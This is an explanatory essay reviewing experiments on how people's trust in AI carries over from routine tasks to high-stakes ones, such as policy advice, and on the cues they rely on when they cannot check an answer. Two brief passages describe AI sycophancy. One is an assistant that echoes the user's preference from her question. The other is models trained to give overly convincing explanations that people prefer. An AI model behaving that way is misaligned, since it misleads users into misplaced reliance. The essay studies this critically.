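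Taken literally, system-wide trust would mean that good aids raise trust in a bad one. In the experiment with eight gauges, the average reliability was just over 96 percent. People who applied that figure to every gauge would trust each perfect aid about 4 percentage points too little and the bad aid 26 points too much. The official is in a similar position if her policy advice is the weak component among many good ones. The published summaries of the gauge experiments emphasize the lost trust in the good aids, but by this arithmetic the excess trust in the bad one is the larger error.

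The smart-home results count against such simple averaging. If students in the one-voice group had averaged the four rooms, the three perfect rooms should have raised their trust in the faulty living room above that of the four-voice group. Instead, it was slightly lower, at 21 against 24. But those students had watched the living room fail many times. The official has a good impression of the AI and has not seen its policy advice fail, so she may be more open to averaging than they were.

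The data from Biswas and colleagues are the most useful here because they cover both good and bad histories. But the reported effect is a difference between people who had used a more accurate assistant and people who had used a less accurate one. Either 90 percent accuracy raised the next estimate, 30 percent accuracy lowered it, or both, so some or all of the 5 points could be distrust. Participants' estimates before their first task could serve as a neutral baseline, but the spillover analysis uses only the second and third tasks.

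More direct support comes from *Human Learning about AI* (2024), which used lab experiments to examine how people form expectations of an AI system's performance. Its main hypothesis, which also covers failure, is that when an AI succeeds at something people find hard, they take this as strong evidence that it is good overall. If so, trust can spread from routine tasks to high-stakes ones, but which successes a person sees may matter more than how many. The official might think better of the assistant's policy advice after one answer that she thought only an expert could give than after three hundred competent summaries.

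Even a long record may not change her estimate of the policy advice much. Suppose she expected 85 percent of briefings to be right at first and now expects 97 percent. The slopes of 0.30 to 0.43, which are probably inflated by stable optimism, would turn that 12-point rise into a rise of 4 to 5 points in her estimate for the policy advice. The record could also make her more certain of her view, so that a weak argument in the recommendation changes it less. The longest of the AI experiments described here gave people 60 interactions with a system, and none followed a long, almost faultless record with a single unfamiliar decision that mattered.

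## How similarity and difficulty shape spillover

Biswas and colleagues measured an average spillover of a few points, but trust may carry over far more between some pairs of tasks than others. The official's 300 good briefings could raise her trust in the recommendation by much more than that average if she thinks of the policy question as one more briefing, but may hardly affect it if she sees the question as a different kind of work.

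### An experiment with a robot and a simulated car

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) expands a 2018 conference paper on how the relation between two tasks affects trust. Its 32 participants took part in two versions of the same experiment. In one, a real robot picked up household objects or found its way around a room. In the other, participants sat in a virtual reality self-driving car that parked or handled maneuvers such as lane merges and roundabouts.

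Participants first sorted the 12 tasks in each version by category and difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the machine to succeed at three of the tasks. Next, they watched it attempt two others, both from the same category and equally hard. The machine either succeeded at both or failed at both. Participants then rated the first three tasks again.

Similarity made a large difference. After the household demonstrations, trust in a task from the same category differed from trust in the task people had watched by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task from the other category. In both versions, the demonstrations also changed ratings more within a category than across categories.

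Ratings changed less across categories than within them, but the change was still statistically distinguishable from zero, and Soh and colleagues conclude that some trust transfers even between unlike tasks. This evidence is fairly weak because they measured change as the absolute difference between two ratings, which is positive whenever someone gives a slightly different answer the second time. They also had no group that rated the tasks twice without seeing a demonstration. Comparing changes within and across categories is more reliable, since random changes should be about equally common in both.

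Participants also completed a standard questionnaire about their trust in the machine as a whole. Their answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstrations, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks from the other category. If a department surveyed its staff on how much they trust their AI assistant, the answers might therefore reflect their trust in it for the work they usually give it, and poorly predict how they would treat its policy advice.

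Difficulty also mattered. About 16 people saw the car succeed. Those who had watched a hard maneuver rated their trust in it and in an easier one 1.25 points apart, while those who had watched an easy maneuver rated their trust in it and in a harder one 2.43 points apart. This result is less certain than it appears, because the article reports a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 3.7, but its averages and standard errors imply about 2.4.

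The household results follow the same pattern, although the article seems to have swapped the two averages, printing 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones. The same sentence describes the gap as smaller for easier tasks, as do the graph's caption and a shorter account of the study, *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019). After failures, the pattern seemed to reverse, with distrust spreading more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

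These gaps reflect levels of trust after the demonstrations, so they do not isolate what people learned from watching. Someone who always doubted that the car could handle a busy roundabout may still doubt it after seeing an easy lane merge, even if their trust in both maneuvers rose equally. But the official will act on her level of trust, and this evidence suggests that people who see a system succeed at easy tasks still have doubts about how it will handle harder ones.

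Each participant saw only two demonstrations and had nothing at stake. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) later studied decisions about whether to delegate to a robot. Soh and colleagues cite this study among experiments with bonuses and penalties in which trust also transferred between tasks.

### Trust as a function over tasks

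Soh and colleagues also built a mathematical model of these results. They treat trust as a function that gives, for any task, the person's estimate of how likely the machine is to succeed. One version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few observed points.

The mean, m(x), is what the person expects for task x before seeing the machine do anything, and it is lower for tasks that look hard. The kernel, k(A, B), measures how similar tasks A and B seem to the person:

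k(A, B) = exp(−d²)

Here d is the distance between the two tasks on a kind of mental map, where similar tasks lie close together. The kernel is 1 for identical tasks and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. After a first observation of task A, the person's expectation for task B changes in proportion:

change for B = k(A, B) × change for A

The full model applies this rule to underlying scores, then converts the scores into probabilities. Applying the rule directly to percentages is simpler and shows the same logic.

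Suppose the official expected the assistant to get 80 percent of report summaries right, and good experience raises this to 95, a change of 15 points. She has not yet asked it to explain a court ruling or to recommend a policy. She would have expected 70 percent for the ruling, which seems close to a summary (d = 0.5, so k = 0.78). For the policy she would have expected 40 percent, and it seems further away (d = 1.25, so k = 0.21). Her new expectations are

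ruling: 70 + 0.78 × 15 ≈ 82

policy: 40 + 0.21 × 15 ≈ 43

If the policy question seems as similar to a summary as the ruling does, perhaps because the assistant answers it in the same layout, her trust in the policy advice rises to about 52. If the question also seems no harder than the ruling, her trust reaches 82.

Only 12 of those 82 points are spillover, because she would have trusted the assistant at 70 on her first day if she had thought the question that easy. Underestimating the difficulty adds 30 points in this example, and overestimating the similarity adds 9. A study that measured only spillover would miss most of the excess trust.

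Trust passes more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. The kernel is the same in both directions, so the model accounts for this difference with a lower starting level of trust for hard tasks. If the official had seen good policy advice first, her trust in the summaries would have started at 80 and could only have risen. Soh and colleagues predicted people's ratings better when they replaced the mean with imaginary past successes and failures.

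The most accurate model combined a Gaussian process with a small neural network. For tasks left out of its training data, its predictions differed from people's ratings by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that gave each person a single level of trust for every task was off by 0.20 for household tasks and 0.22 for driving tasks. Accounting for the task improves the predictions, but a single level of trust already predicts a good deal.

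The model calculates how similar two tasks are from the words that describe them, which can produce badly wrong predictions. For example, it predicts that a person who has seen the robot avoid obstacles in a room would give it an 83 percent chance of navigating to the moon. People wouldn't actually believe this, because they know that navigating to the moon is much harder. The official is less protected from this kind of error when a policy question reads like a request for a briefing, because she may not know what makes the question harder for the assistant.

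### How people generalize from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same kind of inference about language models, with far more data, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In what they call the human generalization function, a person sees what a model got right or wrong and forms a belief about how it would do on another question.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey in which participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, medicine and logic.

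For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, so they could collect more such pairs. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably affect expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. Over random pairs, the predicted chance of a revision was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

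Some of its predictions resemble the asymmetry in the robot experiment. A right answer to a simple question about colors hardly affects beliefs about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to affect them. Vafa and colleagues caution that this pattern does not always hold. If it holds for the official, hundreds of correct dates and figures will barely raise her trust in policy advice that she considers hard, but one embarrassing mistake could lower it.

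They also show that a more capable model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and no other math. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. After trying both, a user gives the first model only arithmetic and the second all three kinds of problem. With 100 problems of each kind, the first model gets all 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300. The second model is at least as good at every kind of problem, but it gives the user 100 wrong answers instead of none. If those wrong answers do more harm than the extra right ones do good, the user would have been better off with the weaker model.

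Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in eight models, including Alpaca, three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate people's expectations and scored how well these matched each model's answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best match, at 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. They then counted wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones, to represent a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99 percent sure it will be right. For this user, GPT-4 had the worst match of the eight, at 0.379, and Alpaca had the best, at 0.392.

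A likely reason is that people see a capable model succeed more often, which also makes them more confident about the questions it will get wrong. But the difference is small, and at the 99 percent setting the score hardly depends on how many questions a model got wrong. It depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on those questions. The two scores imply that people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62 percent chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca 61 percent on the ones it failed.

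Suppose a weak model fails 60 of 100 questions and a strong one fails 20. A user who relied on the wrong answers at those rates would accept about 37 from the weak model and 12 from the strong one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people were no better at anticipating the strongest model's failures than the weakest model's, but not the claim that the strongest model would do more harm overall.

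All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models answer many more of these questions correctly. But people may still assume too much from the similarity between two questions. Llama 2 correctly tracked soccer players who swapped positions in one question, then failed on another with almost the same wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a milder form of this problem in newer models. GPT-5 followed word-count instructions 96 percent of the time, but its score fell to 88 percent when it had to succeed on all ten slightly different versions of a prompt. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the score fell from 83 to 40 percent.

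### Hard for people or hard for AI

How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how well an AI will do it. *Human Learning about AI* tested whether people rely on it anyway, using math problems on which the success rate of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the harder problems, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a human's answers. They raised their estimates of its performance more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

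A newer experiment suggests that these beliefs may have little effect on what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

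Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. Participants saw ten examples of the same kind of task, whereas the official has no such examples of policy advice. Those ten may have been enough for participants to work out what the tool could do, so they had less need to guess from how hard the task is for humans.

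If she does guess, her experience may not fit the easy-to-hard pattern that the robot experiment suggests is fairly safe. The assistant might also find an error in a statistical model that her own analysts had missed for months. She could not have found it herself, but she and her colleagues make policy judgments every week, so the policy question may seem easier to her. Her trust would then pass from a hard task to an easier one, the direction in which Soh and colleagues found that trust transfers more readily.

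### When policy advice looks like a briefing

People may also see two tasks as more closely related when an AI does both than when a person does. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated how well an AI or another person had done on it. Kelly and colleagues chose AIs and people with similar scores on each topic.

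Participants still expected an AI's scores to rise and fall together across topics much more than a person's, even when they saw the real scores after every set. They noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates stayed too close to its overall average. Similarly, the official might never assume that a colleague who writes good summaries should decide policy, but be more willing to assume this about the assistant.

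This is hard to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't change people's beliefs about other questions. One answer may be too little evidence to make someone revise an estimate, while many sets of scores are enough. The trivia topics also shared a format, which could have made them seem more alike than a random pair of benchmark questions.

The way an AI presents itself can make it harder for people to keep tasks separate. In another experiment from *Human Learning about AI*, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a math problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The problems were of two types, marked blue and green. Humans got 78 percent of the blue problems right and 23 percent of the green ones, while the AI got 66 percent of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for green problems.

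When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants ended up using it for both types, compared with 15 percent when the instructions described it as a black box. So even with labels and immediate feedback, a human-like presentation made people more likely to treat the AI as good at both. The experiment did not test whether giving routine and strategic answers the same format has a similar effect, but the results make that plausible.

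Trust may spread even between tasks that are obviously different. *Trust transfer between contexts* describes an experiment in which people played an investment game with several automated agents, then chose teammates from among them for a version of the board game Battleship. They tended to choose the agents they had come to trust in the first game. Information about how well each agent played Battleship seemed to matter only when participants trusted the candidates about equally.

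An investment game mainly tests whether a partner will return your money, so these people had probably learned to trust the agents' intentions more than their skill. That kind of trust, like the official's impression that her assistant is careful, applies to almost any task, even one that clearly requires a different ability.

Trust in the assistant's ability is more likely to mislead her when the policy question looks similar to routine work and no more difficult. She could easily create this situation by asking for an ordinary briefing on the policy and adding, "End with a recommendation." Most of the page would then be the kind of work the assistant has done well 300 times, with the recommendation as the last paragraph.

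## What people rely on when they cannot check the answer

The official can check a date in the briefing against the statute, but she has no comparable way to check the recommendation at the end. She has to judge it by substitute cues, which are observable signs she uses in place of evidence that the answer is right. She might consider whether the rest of the briefing was correct, whether the recommendation matches her own view, or how well the assistant argues for it. Any of these cues can be reliable under some conditions and misleading under others.

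### Successes on familiar items

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested whether people use an AI's answers on familiar topics to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones. Each of the 300 participants saw 30 pictures of either shapes or animals. A script presented as an AI labelled each picture, and participants said whether they thought the label was accurate.

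Half the pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a dog. The rest were obscure animals, such as the markhor (a wild goat), or shapes the researchers had made up and given names like "Scleratice". The AI labeled 80 percent of the first ten pictures correctly, 20 percent of the next ten and 80 percent of the last ten. Nobody told the participants when the AI was wrong.

Participants correctly judged 99.7 percent of the shape labels and 90 percent of the animal labels on familiar pictures. On unfamiliar pictures, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

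Seeing a familiar picture labeled correctly, rather than incorrectly, made people more likely to accept the label on the next unfamiliar picture. The odds of acceptance were 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals. If people accepted half of the labels on unfamiliar pictures after seeing a familiar one labeled incorrectly, they would accept 61 or 62 percent after seeing one labeled correctly. The animal figure is less certain because the coefficient reported with it implies an odds ratio of 1.78.

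The ratios probably reflect more than a reaction to the last picture. Correct familiar labels were much more common in the first and last ten pictures than in the middle ten, so people who had just seen one had usually seen several. The ratios also compare successes with mistakes, so they can't show how much the successes raised trust and how much the mistakes lowered it.

This study is still the closest laboratory match to the official's move from routine work to strategy. As in her office, people could check one kind of answer for themselves and never learned whether the other kind was right, while the AI and the format stayed the same. Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, showed people the correct answer after every item.

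But participants moved from a familiar shape, such as a dog, to an unfamiliar one, such as a markhor, in seconds, and the whole session took a median of 14 minutes, whereas the official has had months of briefings. Participants earned US$4 and had nothing real at stake. They also knew when they were out of their depth, since their confidence averaged 99 out of 100 on familiar shapes and 43 on unfamiliar ones. The official may not feel out of her depth, because she is used to making policy judgments.

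Before the last ten pictures, some participants read a message from the AI saying that its model had been updated. They later reported about 0.7 points more trust, on a seven-point scale, than those who read nothing. Their trust ended up higher than before the AI's bad run, although its accuracy in the last ten pictures was the same for everyone. If the official's assistant announces an upgrade, she may trust its policy advice more even if the upgrade improved only its summaries.

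Success on familiar items predicts success on unfamiliar ones when the AI is about equally good at both. When its accuracy differs between them, Pareek and colleagues point out, relying on its familiar-item performance produces unwarranted trust or distrust. If a briefing misreads a statute, a recommendation that depends on that statute is probably wrong too. But getting every date right is weak evidence that the recommended policy will work, unless the AI's accuracy on dates is correlated with the quality of its policy advice.

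*Too humble for words*, an article about trust in human experts, argues that expert judgment is reliable in fields where events quickly and clearly show which predictions were wrong, and that people don't seem to notice which fields those are. Similarly, AI could be more reliable on questions with known answers, because developers can more easily train and test it on them, and users could fail to notice the difference.

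### Agreement with one's own judgment

People who cannot check an answer can still compare it with their own. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

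In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 cases, and at least 80 percent had given the same answer to each. The model agreed with that usual answer in 40, 70 or 100 percent of these cases, depending on the group. Participants were not told whether the model was right. In ten further cases, they relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often. Some of the confident answers in the first 20 cases were wrong, so people sometimes relied more on the model because it had shared a common mistake.

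A second experiment told participants the model's overall accuracy in the first 20 cases, which was either 50 or 80 percent. Their reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. The official's assistant mostly writes briefings, so an overall accuracy of 98 percent would mostly reflect that work, yet it could lead her to set aside a well-founded disagreement with the assistant's policy advice.

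How much agreement reveals depends on how good her own judgment is. Suppose she and an adviser answer yes-or-no questions independently. She is right with probability q and the adviser with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

The table compares a good adviser with a mediocre one.

| How often she is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
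|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

When a person knows a subject well, she can clearly tell the better adviser from the worse one by how often each agrees with her. When she is only guessing, agreement doesn't help her tell them apart, and when she is usually wrong, the worse adviser agrees with her more often. She can't work out which of these cases she is in from how confident she feels.

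The formula also assumes that the assistant's mistakes are independent of hers. An assistant that picks up her preference from the wording of her question and repeats it back would agree with her every time and be right as often as she is. Lu and Yin warn of a similar risk, that people will rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

### Political agreement and advice about shapes

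Agreement on one subject can also raise trust on another, and this happens with human advisers too. In *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Marks, Copland and colleagues had people sort colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and say whether they agreed with political statements. After each response, participants saw an answer that was attributed to one of four earlier participants but came from an algorithm. Two of these four sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements, and the other two on 20 percent. Within each pair, one was right about 80 percent of the shapes and the other about 50 percent, which is chance.

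Participants saw each source classify 20 shapes and learned each time whether it was right. They then chose whom to consult about new shapes, knowing that good performance could earn them a bonus. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25 percent of the time. In 30 percent of choices, they picked the source that shared their politics but was only guessing, and in 24 percent they picked the accurate source with different politics. They also rated the guessing source as more competent at shapes, at 69 out of 100 compared with 63 for the accurate one.

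The effect may be smaller in the general population, because only the 97 people (of 154) who could reliably say which sources resembled them went on to the choice stage. But those people misjudged each source's accuracy despite having direct evidence of it, and the official has no such evidence about policy advice. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* similarly found that when people judged experts on abortion, agreement with the expert's views mattered over twice as much as the expert's relevant academic background.

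On a policy question, an adviser who shares the official's priorities is more likely to recommend what she would want if the forecasts were right. But shared priorities do not make the forecasts more accurate, just as shared politics did not help anyone recognize a blap.

### Length, fluency and tone

The official can also judge the recommendation by how convincing it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people read answers from three language models, mostly with explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions were hard enough that participants usually had to judge from the text alone.

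Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured this ability by how often a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the model's answer and its stated confidence, which was not a meaningful difference.

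The models had better information about their answers than their explanations conveyed. The probabilities they assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models are now old, and newer ones would get far more of these questions right, but that alone would not help readers spot the answers that are still wrong.

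The researchers had the models write versions of their answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they analyzed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because recognizing a doubtful answer did not give them a better one. The official would have more options, such as asking for a second opinion or postponing the decision. But somebody would first have to establish that the assistant's confidence is related to its accuracy on policy questions, which is hard to do without knowing the right answers.

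An answer's length is a poor cue to its accuracy when the length reflects what readers like. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to give overly convincing explanations by rewarding the responses people prefer, which tend to be long and detailed.

Fluency and agreement can also be hard to separate. *Metacognitive effects of attitudinal (in)congruence on social media* describes an experiment in which information that matched people's attitudes felt easier to process and left them feeling better informed. The official may therefore find a recommendation clear and well argued partly because she already favored it.

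A chatbot's tone also affects whether people accept its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. People agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm and used emojis than when it was neutral. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large but just missed statistical significance, so warmth probably increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong.

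### Why errors leave these cues uncorrected

Participants in that experiment were free to look up the answers, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. They were about as likely to consult an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. They did so more often if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Eighty-two people looked at such sites for every question, and 63 never did. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the task may have changed it. Still, the pattern suggests that substitute cues can also determine which errors people get a chance to discover.

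An official may never be able to check whether policy advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond in that situation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 reasoning questions and discussed five of them with an AI assistant. On the first four, the researchers had the assistant always argue for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it argued against every student's answer.

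In the third of four experiments, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant's conflicting answer was always wrong. The table shows how often students were still persuaded by it.

| Assistant's first four answers | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

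Without feedback, receiving four wrong answers did not clearly protect students from accepting a fifth. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which used questions students were unsure about, the figures were 90 percent for the assistant that had always been right and 89 percent for the one that had always been wrong.

The students could sometimes recognize bad arguments. In disagreements during the first four conversations of that earlier experiment, the assistant arguing for right answers persuaded students 83 percent of the time, and the one arguing for wrong answers persuaded them 53 percent of the time. But rejecting an answer did not make students more wary of the next one. Without confirmation that the assistant had been wrong, they seem to have treated each disagreement separately.

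Jones and colleagues conclude that trust mostly starts high and falls when people see errors. Their results also suggest that known successes can raise reliance. The assistant with four right answers persuaded 67 percent of students who knew its record and 38 percent of those who did not. The feedback that revealed this record also showed students that two of their own confident answers were wrong, which may have made them easier to persuade. Either way, seeing the assistant do well on questions they could check made students more likely to give up a correct answer on one they could not check.

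Track record seems to matter more for AI advisers than for human ones. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, participants followed the AI in the final disagreement 90 percent of the time if it had been right four times, and 55 percent if it had been right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bayes' rule explains why uncheckable errors cannot correct a cue. Suppose the official thinks it equally likely that the assistant's policy advice is right 90 percent of the time or 60 percent. Each observation changes the odds that it is the better adviser:

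new odds = old odds × P(observation if 90% right) / P(observation if 60% right)

If she learns that one recommendation was wrong, the odds that she has the better adviser are multiplied by 0.10/0.40, and the probability falls from 50 to 20 percent. If she sees only a confident, well-written recommendation, the ratio is 1, because either adviser would produce one. Even after a hundred of these, the probability should still be 50 percent.

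When a user cannot check an assistant's answer, she may judge the assistant by whether it agrees with her, so an error they share can increase her trust. Suppose she is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be one that is right 90 percent of the time or one that is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the more accurate assistant would agree with her 66 percent of the time and the less accurate one 54 percent. A single agreement therefore raises the probability that she has the more accurate assistant from 50 to 55 percent, even if both of them are wrong, because she cannot tell that they are.

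Even if the policy visibly disappoints years later, she can blame the economy, the agency that carried it out or a change of government, and she may have forgotten how much the assistant's advice influenced her. Meanwhile, she keeps receiving fluent briefings that turn out to be right. These strengthen her impression that fluent answers are correct, and her experience with policy recommendations gives her no evidence against it.

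## Whether high stakes make people more cautious

Even if the official's trust in the briefings has spread to policy advice, she may become careful again once she realizes the decision is irreversible. Misplaced trust would then do little damage, because it would fade when mistakes could be most serious. In surveys, people say they trust AI less when more is at stake, which gives this objection some support.

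### Less trust for serious decisions

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,921 people in 20 countries about 12 imagined uses of algorithms. Six had low stakes, such as recommending a restaurant or sorting email, and six had high stakes, such as supporting court decisions, selecting job candidates or controlling a car's brakes. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they would be to trust each algorithm and to recommend it. They also answered 14 questions that tested their statistical literacy, the ability to understand and evaluate statistical results.

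People trusted the algorithms less when the stakes were high, and the gap was larger among people with higher statistical literacy. According to the study's statistical model, someone who got every statistics question wrong would rate low-stakes uses, such as booking a restaurant, only 0.25 points above high-stakes ones, such as a court case. The gap would be 0.86 points for someone who got half of the questions right and 1.47 for someone who got them all right.

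The scenarios differed in more than their stakes, though. People could reasonably think that algorithms are better at choosing music than at judging defendants. Many have also used music recommendations for years but have never dealt with a court algorithm. Some of the gap may come from the type of task or from past experience.

Each extra point of self-rated familiarity with algorithms, data and AI, again on a scale from 0 to 5, was associated with 0.55 points more trust. Two extra points would outweigh the 0.86-point gap between low and high stakes, so a heavy user could trust an algorithm with a serious decision more than a light user trusts one with a trivial decision. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust AI may use it more.

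Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, varied only the seriousness of a service and kept the algorithm's reliability the same. They asked 143 German students to choose between an algorithm with a 70 percent chance of performing the service successfully and a human expert with a 60 percent chance. The students earned €4 if the service succeeded. Some students were given a serious service, such as reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files, and others a trivial one, such as choosing recipes or forecasting the weather.

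For the trivial services, 71 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 51 percent for the serious ones. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people who think harder about a serious decision should be more likely to notice that the algorithm has better odds. Instead, the average chance of success fell from about 67 percent for the trivial services to about 65 percent for the serious ones. So when people rely less on AI for serious decisions, they may be more cautious without being better at judging when to trust it.

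Other research suggests that higher risk does not always make people warier of machines. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues had 126 students choose a route for a military convoy when an automated map and an intelligence officer disagreed. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but they did not trust the map any less. Pearson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, who varied the risk and found that people relied on automation more when the risk was higher.

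Even if high stakes lower trust, they may not reduce the spillover. Suppose the official would trust the assistant's policy advice at 70 percent if she had never used it for briefings, and trusts it at 75 percent because she has. If high stakes lower both figures by 20 points, her trust is 55 percent instead of 50. She is more cautious than she was about the briefings, but her routine experience has still raised her trust by 5 points. To answer the objection, researchers need to know whether high stakes shrink that difference.

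### Following a robot through smoke

Experiments on evacuation come closer to showing what people do when they feel in danger. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had people recruited online follow a robot to a meeting room in a simulated office. The robot led some of them there directly and took others on a detour. A message then announced a fire and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

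In the simulated emergency, 71 percent of the people the robot had guided well followed it, compared with 24 percent of those it had guided badly. The shares who said they trusted it were similar, at 66 and 21 percent. Most of the badly guided group treated one poor performance as a reason not to rely on the robot when the simulated danger was life-threatening.

Robinette, Li and colleagues then tried a similar sequence in a real building, in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot controlled by a hidden researcher led volunteers to a conference room. On the way, it took some of them into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot pointed toward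 an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In additional trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had entered.

The sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the contrast with the simulation. If each of the 13 people who had seen the robot do badly had a 24 percent chance of following it, the probability that all 13 would follow it is 0.24^13, or less than one in a hundred million.

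It is less clear that they followed the robot because they trusted it. They may have suspected the fire was staged, or felt they should keep following the robot because researchers had asked them to a few minutes earlier. The Georgia Tech team suggests that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. In a later experiment with a surprise alarm, about 95 percent of participants similarly followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*).

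The smoke experiment is strong evidence against the idea that danger automatically makes people careful. But it is not evidence of spillover, because people followed the robot whether it had guided them well or badly earlier.

### Wrong advice about killing and diagnosis

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied a decision with more time to think. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

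When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent of the time in an online version with 423. In the laboratory, 72 percent of first answers were right, but only 54 percent of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. Murray's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* reports that the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike.

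The participants deferred to a useless adviser even though the stakes were high. But Holbrook and colleagues did not include a trivial version of the task, so the stakes may still have made people somewhat more careful. The experiments also did not test spillover, because the robot had no track record. Holbrook describes spillover well in Murray's article, where he warns that people who see AI do extraordinary things assume that "because it's amazing in this domain, it will be amazing in another".

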